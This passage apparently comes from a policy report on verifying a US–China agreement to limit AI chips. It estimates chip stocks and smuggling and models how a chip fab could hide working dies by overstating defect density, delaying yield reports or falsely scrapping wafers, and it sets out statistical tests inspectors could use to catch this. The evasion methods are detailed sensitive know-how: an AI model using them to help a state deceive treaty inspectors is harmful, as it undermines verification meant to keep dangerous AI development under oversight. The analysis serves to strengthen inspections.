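A similar disagreement came up in an online discussion of a possible deal in which the United States and China would each destroy some of their chips. One participant thought that intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within 5 per cent, which would be enough for a minimal version of the deal. The participant reasoned that ordinary business records would exist, because states wouldn't start hiding chips in earnest until late, and that each government could also work to prove its holdings during the negotiations.

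Another participant doubted that the agencies would do so well. Two prominent estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differed by 50 per cent, and this participant didn't expect governments to do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China and the United States might also reasonably distrust records created by each other's chipmakers, especially if they had little time to check them.

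The reply's better argument concerned the size of the cut. Suppose a state has 100 chips and agrees to destroy 90 per cent of them. It should have 10 left. If the other side failed to count 5, it has 15, which is half as many again as intended. In general, if a share *u* of the original stock goes uncounted and the deal lets the state keep a share *r*, the state exceeds its allowance by *u*/*r*:

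| Agreed cut | Chips it may keep out of 100 | Chips it has if 5 went uncounted | Excess over the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 10% |
| 90% | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| 99% | 1 | 6 | 500% |

The table assumes that the state keeps its full allowance as well as the hidden chips. If it instead had to destroy 90 per cent of the 95 chips the other side counted, it would end up with 14.5, which hardly changes the conclusion. So a 5 per cent error might be tolerable in a modest deal, but not in one that removes nearly all the chips. If the other side overestimated the number of chips, an honest state would face a demand to hand over chips it never had.

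### What outsiders know now

Current public counts are not accurate to within 5 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's tally of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner; one million would be 5 per cent of the total.

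Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The buildings Epoch AI had identified house only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities and lacked a government's power to demand records.

The figure for China is particularly uncertain. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that China had 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, about four times Epoch AI's number. Much of the difference may come from definitions, since a count that includes weaker chips will be higher. Two governments would have to agree on definitions before they could argue about a difference of 5 per cent.

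Some of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, into China in breach of American export controls. Its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted this total for false allegations and for its assumption that the known cases were probably about a quarter of all cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold, which gave 700,000.

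Averaging the two methods narrowed the range. The second method alone allowed for as many as 2.3 million. Both methods rely heavily on journalists' reporting and share some cases. A reporting error could therefore affect both estimates, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the published interval.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, presents a problem like the one an inspector would face at a fab. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites accounted for only about 86,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. These were finished processors worth about $1.7 billion, and they should have been far easier to track than rejected dies.

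The smuggled total has probably grown since 2025. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced likely routes by which restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including university purchases and shipments through South-East Asia.

A few thousand dies hidden at a fab could matter even though smuggled chips are far more numerous. Even the low estimate of 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 750 times what the banned training run would need for a month. But those chips are scattered among many buyers, and CSIS argues that the important measure is the computing power one laboratory can bring together, rather than the national total. A state that hid dies at its own fab would have them all in one place from the start.

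Old chips also soon become a small part of the total. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 per cent of capacity is always less than a year old. Even if an agreement began with a poor count of existing chips, its parties could know where most of the world's computing power was a year or two later, provided new chips were counted well and production kept growing.

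### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

The same growth pulls a fixed number and a fixed percentage apart. If capacity kept growing at 3.3-fold a year from about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the two kinds of threshold would compare like this:

| End of year | World stock (H100-equivalents) | 1.5% of the stock | 10,000 as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 million | 330,000 | 0.045% |
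| 2026 | 73 million | 1.1 million | 0.014% |
| 2027 | 240 million | 3.6 million | 0.004% |

An inspector who always found 98.5 per cent of the chips would miss eleven times as many in 2027 as in 2025. To be able to notice 10,000 missing H100-equivalents in both years, the inspector would need to become eleven times as accurate. A fixed significant quantity creates the same difficulty at a large plutonium plant, but throughput there doesn't triple every year.

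A fixed limit in H100-equivalents becomes harder to police as chips get faster, even if the fab starts no more wafers. In Epoch AI's median estimates, the 169,000 chips smuggled in 2024 amounted to 159,000 H100-equivalents, and the 280,000 smuggled in 2025 amounted to 480,000. At those averages, 10,000 H100-equivalents would be about 10,600 chips in 2024 but only about 5,800 in 2025, so an inspector would have to notice roughly half as many missing dies.

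Better training methods further reduce the number of chips that would matter. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with a given amount of computing become more capable over time, so a limit fixed in FLOP permits more capable models each year. Suppose chip speed doubled every year and the computing needed for some dangerous ability halved every year. If reaching that ability took 386 chips and a month of training at the start, it would take only 24 chips and a month of training two years later. These rates are assumptions, but any steady improvement would reduce the number of chips needed.

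Cost wouldn't prevent this. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 386 H100s would have cost about $12 million in 2025. Alexander says in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, so the same amount would cost less than $6 million two years later.

A percentage threshold makes sense if the main fear is that a hidden project will overtake the monitored ones, because its chances depend on its share of the world's computing power. If the main fear is an ability that would be dangerous no matter who had it, the threshold has to be an absolute number of chips, and that number has to fall as chips and methods improve. The production caps in the draft treaty would somewhat ease the conflict between the two thresholds, because if a fab's output stayed level, a given percentage error would hide the same number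 of dies each month, although the hidden dies would still add up.

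## How much output claimed losses could conceal

Every wafer of a given product carries the same number of dies, so an inspector who has counted the wafers knows exactly how many dies the fab started. The month's account for them is

dies started = dies shipped + rejects + dies on scrapped wafers + samples + change in work in progress

Dies shipped are the good ones that leave for packaging. Samples are dies that engineers destroy to study them, and work in progress means the wafers still on the line.

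The arithmetic is simpler if the assumed fab finishes 10,000 wafers a month, instead of starting 10,000. It then tests 600,000 dies of 8 cm² each. If it declares 0.10 killer defects per square centimetre, the Poisson model gives a die yield of exp(−0.8), or 44.9 per cent. This is lower than the 60 per cent assumed so far but still plausible. Epoch AI, estimating the production cost of Nvidia's B200, an AI processor with two dies of about this size, put the die yield between 40 and 70 per cent, with 60 most likely.

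### A false balance still adds up

With some further assumptions about scrap and samples, the fab's account for one month might look like this:

| Entry | Wafers | Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 10,600 | 636,000 |
| Finished, and shipped to packaging as good dies | 10,000 (with the row below) | 269,600 |
| Finished, and rejected at test | | 330,400 |
| Lost with scrapped wafers | 500 | 30,000 |
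| Used as samples | 20 | 1,200 |
| Added to work in progress | 80 | 4,800 |

The last five rows add up to the first. They would still add up if the fab had secretly shipped 22,000 more good dies and recorded them as rejects. An inspector who asked to see the rejects might find some missing, but the fab could replace them with dies from wafers it had written off, or keep the good dies in the reject store until it needed them.

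Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection of fabs, including inventory audits, as highly feasible and possible within a year. That seems fair for counting wafers and dies. But an audit compares the stock with the records, and the two agree when output is hidden in claimed losses.

Work in progress is a less promising place to hide dies. If a wafer takes four months to finish, the line holds about 42,000 wafers carrying 2.5 million dies, so a small misstatement would hide a lot of output. But the wafers sit in carriers that an inspector can count, and every wafer has to leave the line eventually. A fab that falsely listed finished wafers as unfinished would have to explain them a few months later, probably as scrap.

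The delay between making wafers and shipping finished chips can also make a fab appear to be hiding output when it is not. Epoch AI assumes that a processor's wafer leaves the fab about 10 weeks before the finished product ships. If the fab's output grew by 5 per cent a month, an inspector who compared this month's finished chips with this month's wafers would see an apparent shortage of nearly 11 per cent, or 29,000 chips.

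### Hiding dies behind chance

Yields vary from lot to lot, and a fab could hope that an inspector would mistake missing dies for bad luck. Suppose the average yields of the lots differ with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that one lot's yield says nothing about the next one's. The month's 10,000 wafers make up 400 lots, so the standard error of the monthly average is

5 ÷ √400 = 0.25 percentage points

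or 1,500 dies. By the nuclear inspectors' rule of 3.29 standard deviations, the smallest loss an inspector could reliably detect at the fab is about 5,000 dies a month, or 1.8 per cent of declared output. Over a year it is about 17,000 dies, only 0.5 per cent of output.

If lots varied by 10 points, as in the earlier example, these figures would double. They would still be modest, but they depend on the inspector knowing what the fab's yield should average in the long run.

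An inspector might know this if the fab had reported honestly for a year before it began to cheat. The year's average would have a small error, which would raise the detectable loss in the first dishonest month to about 5,100 dies. After a year of cheating, the inspector could compare the two years and detect a steady loss of about 2,000 dies a month. A fab that starts cheating late can therefore hide little output, provided that its process stays the same. If a fab overstates its losses from its first day, the inspector has no honest year to use for comparison.

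### Hiding dies behind an unknown yield

Suppose the fab's true defect density is 0.09 per square centimetre but it declares 0.10. The true yield is exp(−0.72), or 48.7 per cent, and the declared yield is 44.9 per cent. The fab could conceal the difference of about 22,000 working dies a month, or 270,000 a year.

That is more than four times what random variation could hide in a month and about 16 times what it could hide in a year, because random variation averages out over time and a false claim doesn't.

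The claim would look unremarkable on any single wafer. The 60 dies on a wafer cover 480 cm², so the fab would claim 48 killer defects per wafer when there were really 43. It would report 33 dies as failed, though about two of them worked.

In general, if the fab overstates its defect density by Δ*D*, the hidden dies as a share of declared output are

exp(*A* × Δ*D*) − 1

where *A* is the area of the die. The number of wafers and the true defect density both cancel out. For an 8 cm² die and an overstatement of 0.01, the share is 8.3 per cent, whether the fab is large or small and whether its process is clean or dirty.

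An overstatement of 0.01 is small by industry standards. Cutress (2020), in *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, wrote that anything below 0.5 defects per square centimetre is usually a good result. At 0.5, fewer than 2 per cent of the example's dies would work, so a fab could meet that standard and still be useless for making large AI processors. Knowing that a fab meets it therefore does little to narrow down the fab's output.

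Informed outsiders can't estimate the yield much more precisely. Epoch AI's range for the B200's dies, 40 to 70 per cent, corresponds to 240,000 to 420,000 working dies a month at the example fab. Within that range, Epoch AI's distribution implies a 4 per cent chance of a yield as low as the false figure, 44.9 per cent, and a 13 per cent chance of one as low as the true figure, 48.7 per cent. Someone who relied on this estimate would find the false figure suspiciously low, but would find the true figure rather low as well. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives the usual range for advanced processes as 50 to 85 per cent, with larger dies at the lower end, so even an honest report of 48.7 per cent would fall below the usual range.

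The example fab is large. Epoch AI's figures imply that four leading American designers of AI chips together used about 345,000 of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025, roughly three times the fab's annual output. If all of those wafers had carried dies of the example's size, the same overstatement would have hidden about 775,000 dies.

If each hidden die eventually performed like an H100, the fab would accumulate 10,000 H100-equivalents in about two weeks, roughly the number at which a single data centre becomes easy to see from space. To keep the hidden total below 10,000 for a whole year, the inspector would have to know the fab's defect density to within 0.0004 per square centimetre, or about one killer defect on every five wafers.

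### Changing the assumptions

These results depend on the Poisson model, the choice of a large die, and the assumption that the fab's process is stable. The table changes one assumption at a time. In all but the last two rows, the fab declares a defect density of 0.10 when the true value is 0.09.

| Case | Working dies hidden per month | Share of declared output |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson model, 8 cm² dies | 22,500 | 8.3% |
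| Clustered defects (negative binomial, *a* = 2) | 18,300 | 6.0% |
| Defects clustered both within and between wafers | 15,100 | 4.5% |
| Dies of 1 cm² | 43,700, with the area of 5,500 large dies | 1.0% |
| A new process, with improvements reported two months late | 22,300 on average | 10.1% |
| Honest yield, but 1% of wafers falsely reported as scrap | 2,900 | 1.0% |

Clustering makes yield less sensitive to defect density, so it also makes the false claim less useful. The third row uses a formula from Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan's *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* that allows defects to cluster at several levels at once. If clustering were equally strong within and between wafers, the fab's true yield at a defect density of 0.09 would be 58 per cent.

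The fab can also misstate how strongly its defects cluster. If it honestly declares a defect density of 0.10 but claims a cluster parameter of 4 when the true value is 2, the expected yield based on its declaration falls from 51.0 to 48.2 per cent, and it can hide about 17,000 dies a month. An inspector who had measured every defect on every wafer but used only the average density would not notice. Bogdanov and colleagues write that clustering in effect disappears once the parameter exceeds 4 or 5, so the Poisson formula is adequate. At a value of 5, however, that formula still underestimates the example fab's output by 16,000 dies a month, an error that can be too large for an inspector even if it is acceptable to an engineer.

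A wafer has room for at least 480 dies of 1 cm², and the false claim would hide more of these small dies than large ones. But each has only an eighth of the area of a large die, so the total silicon hidden would fall by three-quarters. False yield claims would therefore pose less of a risk to an agreement if AI processors used small dies, though their makers could join several dies in one package.

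#### A process that is still improving

The table's figures for the new process are based on an assumed true defect density that starts at 0.15 and falls by 5 per cent a month. That rate is within the range of improvement in Leachman's survey, although the survey measured yield losses rather than defect densities. Each month, the fab reports the density it had, or would have had, two months earlier. Over the year, its true yield rises from 30 to 51 per cent, while its declared yield rises from 26 to 47 per cent. It hides about 267,000 dies, nearly as many as the fab with the stable process.

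A delayed yield curve would probably be harder to challenge than a constant false figure. It has exactly the shape of a real curve because it is the fab's own yield history shifted later in time. An inspector who compared it with other fabs' records would see a slightly slow start and a normal rate of learning. The inspector would also have no fixed true yield to use as a baseline, since yield is supposed to change every month.

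The fab can't extend the delay indefinitely without looking incompetent. When improvement stops, the declared yield should catch up with the true one, and the fab would have to stop hiding dies or falsely claim that yield had leveled off at a lower rate. But by then a new generation of processors may have started its own ramp, where the fab could hide dies in the same way.

#### Lots that go wrong together

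Correlation between lots doesn't change how many dies a false claim frees, but it does change how many an inspector could notice. Lots that pass through the same machine in the same week tend to share its faults. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, which *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026), a study of light-sensor production, defines as the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups. If each group contains *m* lots and the intraclass correlation is *r*, the standard error of the average grows by a factor of

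√(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

The table keeps the standard deviation of individual lot yields at 5 percentage points. It assumes that the inspector knows the long-run yield and that random variation in yield is independent from month to month.

| How the 400 lots are related | Smallest detectable loss in a month | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5,000 | 17,000 |
| 20 groups of 20, with *r* = 0.5 | 16,000 | 55,000 |
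| All 400 share one influence, with *r* = 0.1 | 32,000 | 109,000 |

The last row assumes only a mild common influence, which typically moves the whole month's yield up or down by 1.6 points. That is enough to make the smallest detectable monthly loss larger than the 22,000 dies that the false defect density frees each month. Even an inspector who knew the fab's long-run yield exactly could easily miss the fraud in any one month. A year of data would reveal it, because the 270,000 missing dies would be well above the smallest detectable annual loss of 109,000, but by then the state would have had most of a year to use the first of them.

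Correlation is the only change that makes the uncertainty from chance close in size to the uncertainty from the inspector not knowing the fab's yield level. If the common influence lasted for years instead of a month, as it might with a permanently dirty machine, the two kinds of uncertainty would be hard to tell apart, because the influence would be part of that yield level.

#### Wafers falsely reported as scrap

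One per cent of the finished wafers is 100 wafers, which hold about 2,900 working dies if the defect density is 0.09. A fab would have to falsely write off nearly 8 per cent of its finished wafers to hide as much output as it could by claiming a false defect density. The whole line is supposed to lose only about 5 per cent, so the false write-offs would stand out much more than the false density.

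#### What drives the answer

The amount of hidden output depends most on the inspector's uncertainty about the fab's average defect density multiplied by the die area. The inspector can measure the area with a ruler, so the effort should go into estimating the density. Halving the possible overstatement of density to 0.005 cuts the hidden output to 11,000 dies a month, and doubling it to 0.02 raises the hidden output to 47,000. If the cluster parameter is known, choosing between the Poisson and negative binomial models changes the base case by only about 4,000 dies a month.

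Besides defect density, the main source of uncertainty is the definition of a good die. In the earlier example, accepting dies with some faulty blocks raised the month's output by almost 100,000 dies, with no change in the defects. An inspector who knew the defect density exactly but let the fab choose the pass mark could therefore be wrong about output by more than the largest figure in the table of hidden dies. Counting more wafers or waiting longer would not help with either problem.

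### What a hidden die still needs

To turn 270,000 freed dies into AI chips, a state would also need memory, packaging and other parts, which claimed die losses would not hide. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 logic dies made up 13 to 14 per cent of what the leading American designers spent on components. High-bandwidth memory accounted for 63 per cent, packaging for 15 per cent, and other parts, such as power supplies, for 9 per cent.

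If the state paired the dies, as Nvidia does in the B200, it would need memory for 135,000 packages. At the B200's 192 gigabytes each, that comes to 26 million gigabytes, which would cost about $390 million at $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI considered most likely.

That would have been about 1 per cent of the world market in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three major suppliers were effectively sold out, and big customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. A secret buyer would have had to outbid companies that watch this market closely.

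However, an agreement that capped the number of AI chips might loosen the memory market again, because memory makers would lose much of their demand and have spare capacity. A state could also buy the memory before the agreement began. Epoch AI cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that Samsung shipped around 7 million memory stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect. If those were 16-gigabyte stacks, as Epoch AI assumes, the hidden dies would need less than a quarter of that month's shipments, though the older memory would make them slower.

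A diversion of this size wouldn't show up in public figures. Epoch AI attributed about 90 per cent of 2025's memory supply to four American designers. The other 10 per cent, about $3.5 billion, includes other customers, parts in storage and errors in the estimates. The hidden purchase would be about a ninth of that 10 per cent. Inspectors with access to the memory makers' own books should be more likely to detect it, though those makers also report losses of their own from failed dies and stacks.

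Packaging would take a similar share of world capacity. Assuming that 15 of these packages fit on each of the silicon wafers that connect processors to memory, 135,000 packages would take 9,000 wafers. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC had capacity for about 640,000 such wafers in 2025, so 9,000 would be 1.4 per cent of its capacity. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the constraint eased as TSMC expanded.

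Some packages would also fail. Epoch AI puts the packaging yield for the B200 between 65 and 95 per cent, which would leave the state with between 88,000 and 128,000 working two-die processors. A covert packaging line with less practice than TSMC's would probably have a yield nearer the lower end of that range, or below it. Epoch AI gives yields of 95 to 99 per cent for simpler packages on a mature line.

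The fab also has to know which of its declared rejects work. In the base case, only about 7 per cent of the 330,400 do, so two picked at random and packaged together would both work less than once in 200 attempts. The fab therefore has to keep the true test results as well as the false ones it shows the inspector. Keeping the true results is a risk for the conspirators, since whoever picks out the good dies needs them and an employee could copy them. The fab also needs unrecorded tester time for wafers it has falsely scrapped.

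A wafer typically spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting, according to Epoch AI, and then about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final test. A state that had everything else ready would therefore need roughly 9 to 12 weeks to turn a hidden wafer into AI processors. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days, so an inspector of chip fabs has longer to react, at least until the state has built up a stock of finished processors.

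How much to subtract for all this depends on who controls the other factories. Koopmanschap and Barten base their confidence in chip tracking on a few companies. If those companies are in different countries, a state would need accomplices abroad and might finish almost no chips. If the state has its own makers of memory, advanced packaging and processors, the only certain deduction is for packaging losses, and the other requirements would give it more false accounts to keep consistent.

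Processors are easier to conceal in the wider market than memory or packaging. The four American designers used about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced logic wafers in 2025, but 87 per cent of its advanced packaging. Apple alone probably used more of the newest wafers than all four together. A few thousand wafers are a small part of TSMC's advanced logic output, so an inspector with limited resources who has already spent many months at a fab might learn more by moving to a memory or packaging plant than by staying.

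### Where the nuclear analogy fails

A fab's material balance resembles a plutonium plant's, but the uncertainty lies in the claimed losses rather than in measurement. A fab can count its dies exactly, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and a clever cheat will make sure it is. Sigma-MUF, the measurement uncertainty in MUF, would also be zero and would not help an inspector detect hidden output.

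The arithmetic of systematic error applies to fabs because an error in the estimate of a fab's average yield repeats every month. The rule of 3.29 standard deviations covers only chance variation around that average. An inspector who relied on that rule alone would report a detection limit of 5,000 dies a month but could miss more than four times that number.

Ordinary losses are also proportionally much larger at a fab than at a reprocessing plant. Japan's Rokkasho plant wrote off about 4 kilograms of plutonium in 2007, when it separated 1,880 kilograms. The example fab writes off more than half of the dies it tests, so it could hide 22,000 dies by falsifying only 7 per cent of its rejects. If the Rokkasho operator had falsified 7 per cent of its write-offs, it would have gained about 300 grams of plutonium, far less than one significant quantity.

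Baker also notes that uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, while chip factories release nothing comparable. But Baker adds that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium, which helps chip inspectors.

The record of nuclear safeguards is less reassuring than it looks, because inspectors have hardly ever had to catch a government trying to divert material from a declared plant. Baker found no sign that any state had ever tried to divert a significant quantity from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to, but never did. The states that cheated mostly used facilities they had not declared. Inspections may well have deterred diversion from declared plants, but this still leaves few precedents for detecting it. Hiding good dies among the rejects at a declared fab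 would be the same kind of cheating, the kind with the fewest nuclear precedents to learn from.

A hidden processor also falls further behind new ones every year, whereas plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years. Baker suggests that states could keep old AI chips in storage until they are obsolete, instead of having inspectors watch their destruction. The same could work for rejected dies, though better training methods might keep an old die dangerous for longer than its speed suggests.

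The most useful difference between chips and plutonium is that a rejected die can be retested, while plutonium in waste is hard to measure. The IAEA's "retained waste" category covers material that the operator considers unrecoverable for now. This material leaves the plant's inventory but stays in storage under safeguards. If an agreement treated rejected dies this way, inspectors could retest them while they remained in storage, and would not have to take the fab's yield on trust or infer it from a model.

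## Testing a factory's claimed losses

The example fab claims 330,400 rejects in a month, but only about 308,000 of its dies are dead. Its account still balances, so an inspector has to compare the claim with something outside the account. That could be the fab's past yields, a prediction from other evidence, or the rejected dies themselves.

### Looking for a small, persistent shortfall

The easiest check uses figures that the fab already reports. Each month the inspector subtracts the declared number of good dies from the number expected. One month's shortfall may mean nothing, but a fab that keeps hiding dies will fall short more often than chance would explain. An inspector who only compares each month's shortfall with a single-month alarm threshold ignores that pattern.

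Factories have long used cumulative-sum tests to notice when a machine drifts slightly off target. The best known is Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. If *x*ₜ is the shortfall in month *t*, the inspector keeps a running score

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

that starts at zero, and raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit *h*. Subtracting the allowance *k* every month keeps ordinary bad luck from piling up. The score can't fall below zero, so a fab can't use a run of good months as credit against a later fraud. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, give half a standard deviation as the usual choice of *k*, which suits the test to a shift of one standard deviation.

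Suppose the example fab has reported honestly long enough for the inspector to expect 292,000 good dies a month, with a standard deviation of 1,500. In April the fab starts hiding 1,500 dies a month, which is a quarter of a percentage point of yield. The inspector sets *k* at 750 dies and *h* at 6,000. With these settings, an honest fab would trigger a false alarm about once in 28 years. The monthly shortfalls below are invented.

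| Month | Dies hidden | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 1,200 | 450 |
| February | 0 | −1,050 | 0 |
| March | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| April | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,050 |
| May | 1,500 | 450 | 750 |
| June | 1,500 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| July | 1,500 | 2,100 | 3,600 |
| August | 1,500 | 1,200 | 4,050 |
| September | 1,500 | 2,400 | 5,700 |
| October | 1,500 | 1,950 | 6,900 |

The score passes 6,000 in October, by which time the fab has hidden 10,500 dies. No single month's shortfall in the table would trigger an alarm, even at a threshold of about 2,470 dies, which is low enough to cause a false alarm every 20 months. On average, Page's test would catch a fraud of this size in about eight months, while a single-month threshold with the same rate of false alarms would take about 25.

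The larger fraud in the earlier example, 22,000 dies a month, would set off the alarm in its first month. If a factor affecting all the lots raised the monthly standard deviation to 9,600 dies, and the inspector scaled *k* and *h* to match, detection would take about three months.

This test depends on the inspector expecting 292,000 good dies a month. If the fab cheats from its first day, the inspector will expect 269,600 instead. The shortfalls will then average zero, and the score will behave as it would at an honest fab, however long the fraud lasts.

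One version of the test is designed for processes that are off target from the start. According to the documentation for the statistics program JMP, Lucas and Crosier (1982) gave the score a head start instead of beginning at zero. The alarm then comes sooner if the process is already off target, with little effect if it isn't. But this requires a known target, such as the width given in a machine shop's drawing of a part, and nobody has an equivalent specification for the correct yield of a fab.

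### What the safeguards statisticians found

Nuclear statisticians faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, compared six tests on a model reprocessing plant that handled 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. The plant calculated its material balance every five working days, for 60 periods, without recalibrating its instruments. The standard deviation was 4 kilograms for one balance but 154 kilograms for all 60 together, because the same instrument biases affected every balance. If the plant had recalibrated after each period, the standard deviation for all 60 would have been about 21 kilograms, ignoring biases in the inventory measurements.

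A statistician can try to remove a repeated bias by subtracting from each balance the part that earlier balances would have predicted. Avenhaus and colleagues applied Page's test to the balances with and without this correction, allowing a total false alarm rate of 5 per cent:

| Loss | Chance of detection, uncorrected balances | Chance of detection, corrected balances |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, spread over the first 40 periods | 9% | 99.8% |
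| 50 kg, spread over all 60 periods | 9% | 5% |
| 500 kg, spread over all 60 periods | 94% | 26% |

With the correction, the test detects a steady loss well once the loss stops, but is of no use while it continues. A steady loss from the first period looks the same as the error from a badly calibrated instrument, so the correction removes it along with the real biases. In the first row, the test gave no useful warning while the plutonium was disappearing. It raised the alarm only after the 40th period, at about the 50th on average, because the balances changed when the loss ended.

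A fab that overstated its defects from its first day would be easiest to catch if it stopped doing so, because its declared yield would suddenly rise. Even then, the rise would look like a process improvement, which fabs are expected to make.

The uncorrected balances revealed the loss of 500 kilograms, but only because it was more than three times the 154-kilogram error. The researchers could calculate that error because they knew how inaccurate each instrument might be. At a fab, the corresponding error is the inspector's uncertainty about the average yield, which no laboratory certificate limits. The researchers also assumed that the operator's data were genuine, which an inspector at a fab would be trying to establish.

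More frequent balances help less than one might expect. If the operator knows which tests the inspector uses and spreads the loss to avoid detection, the inspector gets the best guaranteed chance of detecting it by adding up the whole period and ignoring the balances in between. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, reached the same test by treating inspection as a game between the two sides. But the inspector then learns nothing until the end of the period. According to *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, no test can be both the most sensitive and the quickest.

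Burr and colleagues looked for a compromise. A yearly test with a 95 per cent chance of catching a given loss has only a 75 per cent chance if the operator spreads the loss from July to the following June, because half of it falls in each year. Page's test, run monthly and set to give a false alarm every 20 years, caught 79 per cent of these losses. Adding a yearly test raised that to 88 per cent, but the paper also gives 89 per cent for Page's test alone, so the benefit of combining them is unclear. Page's test was far better at catching sudden thefts. It caught 96 per cent of losses half as large that occurred within a single month, while the yearly test caught 50 per cent.

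Inspectors also have to estimate how much the balances vary by chance. In *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, Burr and Hamada (2013) studied how errors in that estimate affect the tests. A fab could exploit this by varying how many dies it hid each month while the inspector was still estimating the normal variation. If this doubled the apparent standard deviation to 3,000 dies, the inspector would have to double the alarm limit too.

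In a chip agreement, Page's test would mainly make it hard for a fab to start cheating later, or to cheat more than before, as long as its process is stable. The inspector needs different evidence to find out whether the level of losses the fab originally claimed was true.

### Predicting the yield from other evidence

An inspector could try to estimate the expected yield without using the fab's test results. Engineers already make such estimates to plan production and trace faults, but some of the evidence they use would be easier for a fab to falsify than the rest.

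#### Counting defects

Inspection machines photograph wafers between steps and mark anything out of place. Counting enough defects to test the declared density is easy. The dies on one wafer of the example cover 480 cm², so a wafer should have 48 killer defects at the declared density of 0.10 per square centimetre and about 43 at the true density of 0.09. If defects landed independently, 22 wafers would be enough to tell the two densities apart, with a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either one for the other. Clustering would increase the number of wafers needed, but the fab finishes 10,000 a month.

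Most visible flaws do no harm, which makes it hard to estimate losses from photographs. If an inspector assumed that 10 per cent of the flaws the machine marks kill a die, when the true figure was 9 per cent, the inspector would calculate a density of fatal flaws of 0.10 instead of 0.09 and accept the fraud in full. Photographing more wafers would not reduce that error. Engineers find the fatal share by comparing the photographs with electrical test results, which are the records in doubt. Baron and colleagues also found at IBM that some failures leave nothing to photograph.

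#### Test structures

Fabs print small electrical test patterns in the strips between dies, where the saw will cut. One is a long, winding wire that stops conducting if a defect breaks it. Another is a pair of interlocking combs, and current flows between them if a defect joins them. An inspector could measure these patterns with fairly simple equipment and wouldn't need to understand the chips beside them. The patterns go through the same machines as the product, so it would be hard to make them fail without harming real dies.

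The test patterns are small. If each wafer had 2 cm² of them, an assumed figure, the inspector would need measurements from about 5,300 wafers to see as many defects as on the dies of 22 wafers. That is half a month's output, which is feasible if the fab measures the patterns anyway and inspectors watch it do so. The fab could still cheat by designing fragile patterns, with thinner wires than the product has. The inspector would therefore need to approve the design, and then work out how a pattern's failure rate relates to that of a processor with many layers of wiring.

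#### Patterns of failure

False rejects must also match the pattern of real failures on the wafer map. Real failures cluster, and they repeat from wafer to wafer when the printing mask has a flaw. If a fab picked its false rejects at random, its failures would look too evenly scattered. However, it would be adding only about two false failures to 31 real ones on each wafer, and a careful fab could choose good dies next to bad ones. It could also copy the detailed test readings of dies that had really failed, though an inspector might find the duplicates. This evidence is therefore better for catching a careless fab than for estimating the yield.

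#### Other products on the same line

A phone chip made on the same machines should have a similar defect density. At the two densities in the example, the yield of a 1 cm² phone chip would be 91.4 or 90.5 per cent. Results for about 11,000 chips, which fit on 23 wafers, would be enough to detect this small difference.

The phone chip's customer can help check the factory's figures, since it knows how many good chips arrived. The comparison fails if a defect is more likely to ruin one design than the other. Closely packed wires short-circuit more easily than widely spaced ones, and a 10 per cent difference in vulnerability would again be as large as the fraud.

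#### How good a prediction would have to be

Suppose an inspector used all this evidence to predict the defect density with a standard error of 10 per cent, or 0.01 per square centimetre. By the usual rule of 3.29 standard deviations, the smallest overstatement the inspector could reliably detect would be 0.033 per square centimetre. At a declared density of 0.10, an overstatement of that size would hide about 81,000 dies a month, or 30 per cent of declared output. To detect an overstatement of 0.01, the inspector would need a standard error of about 0.003.

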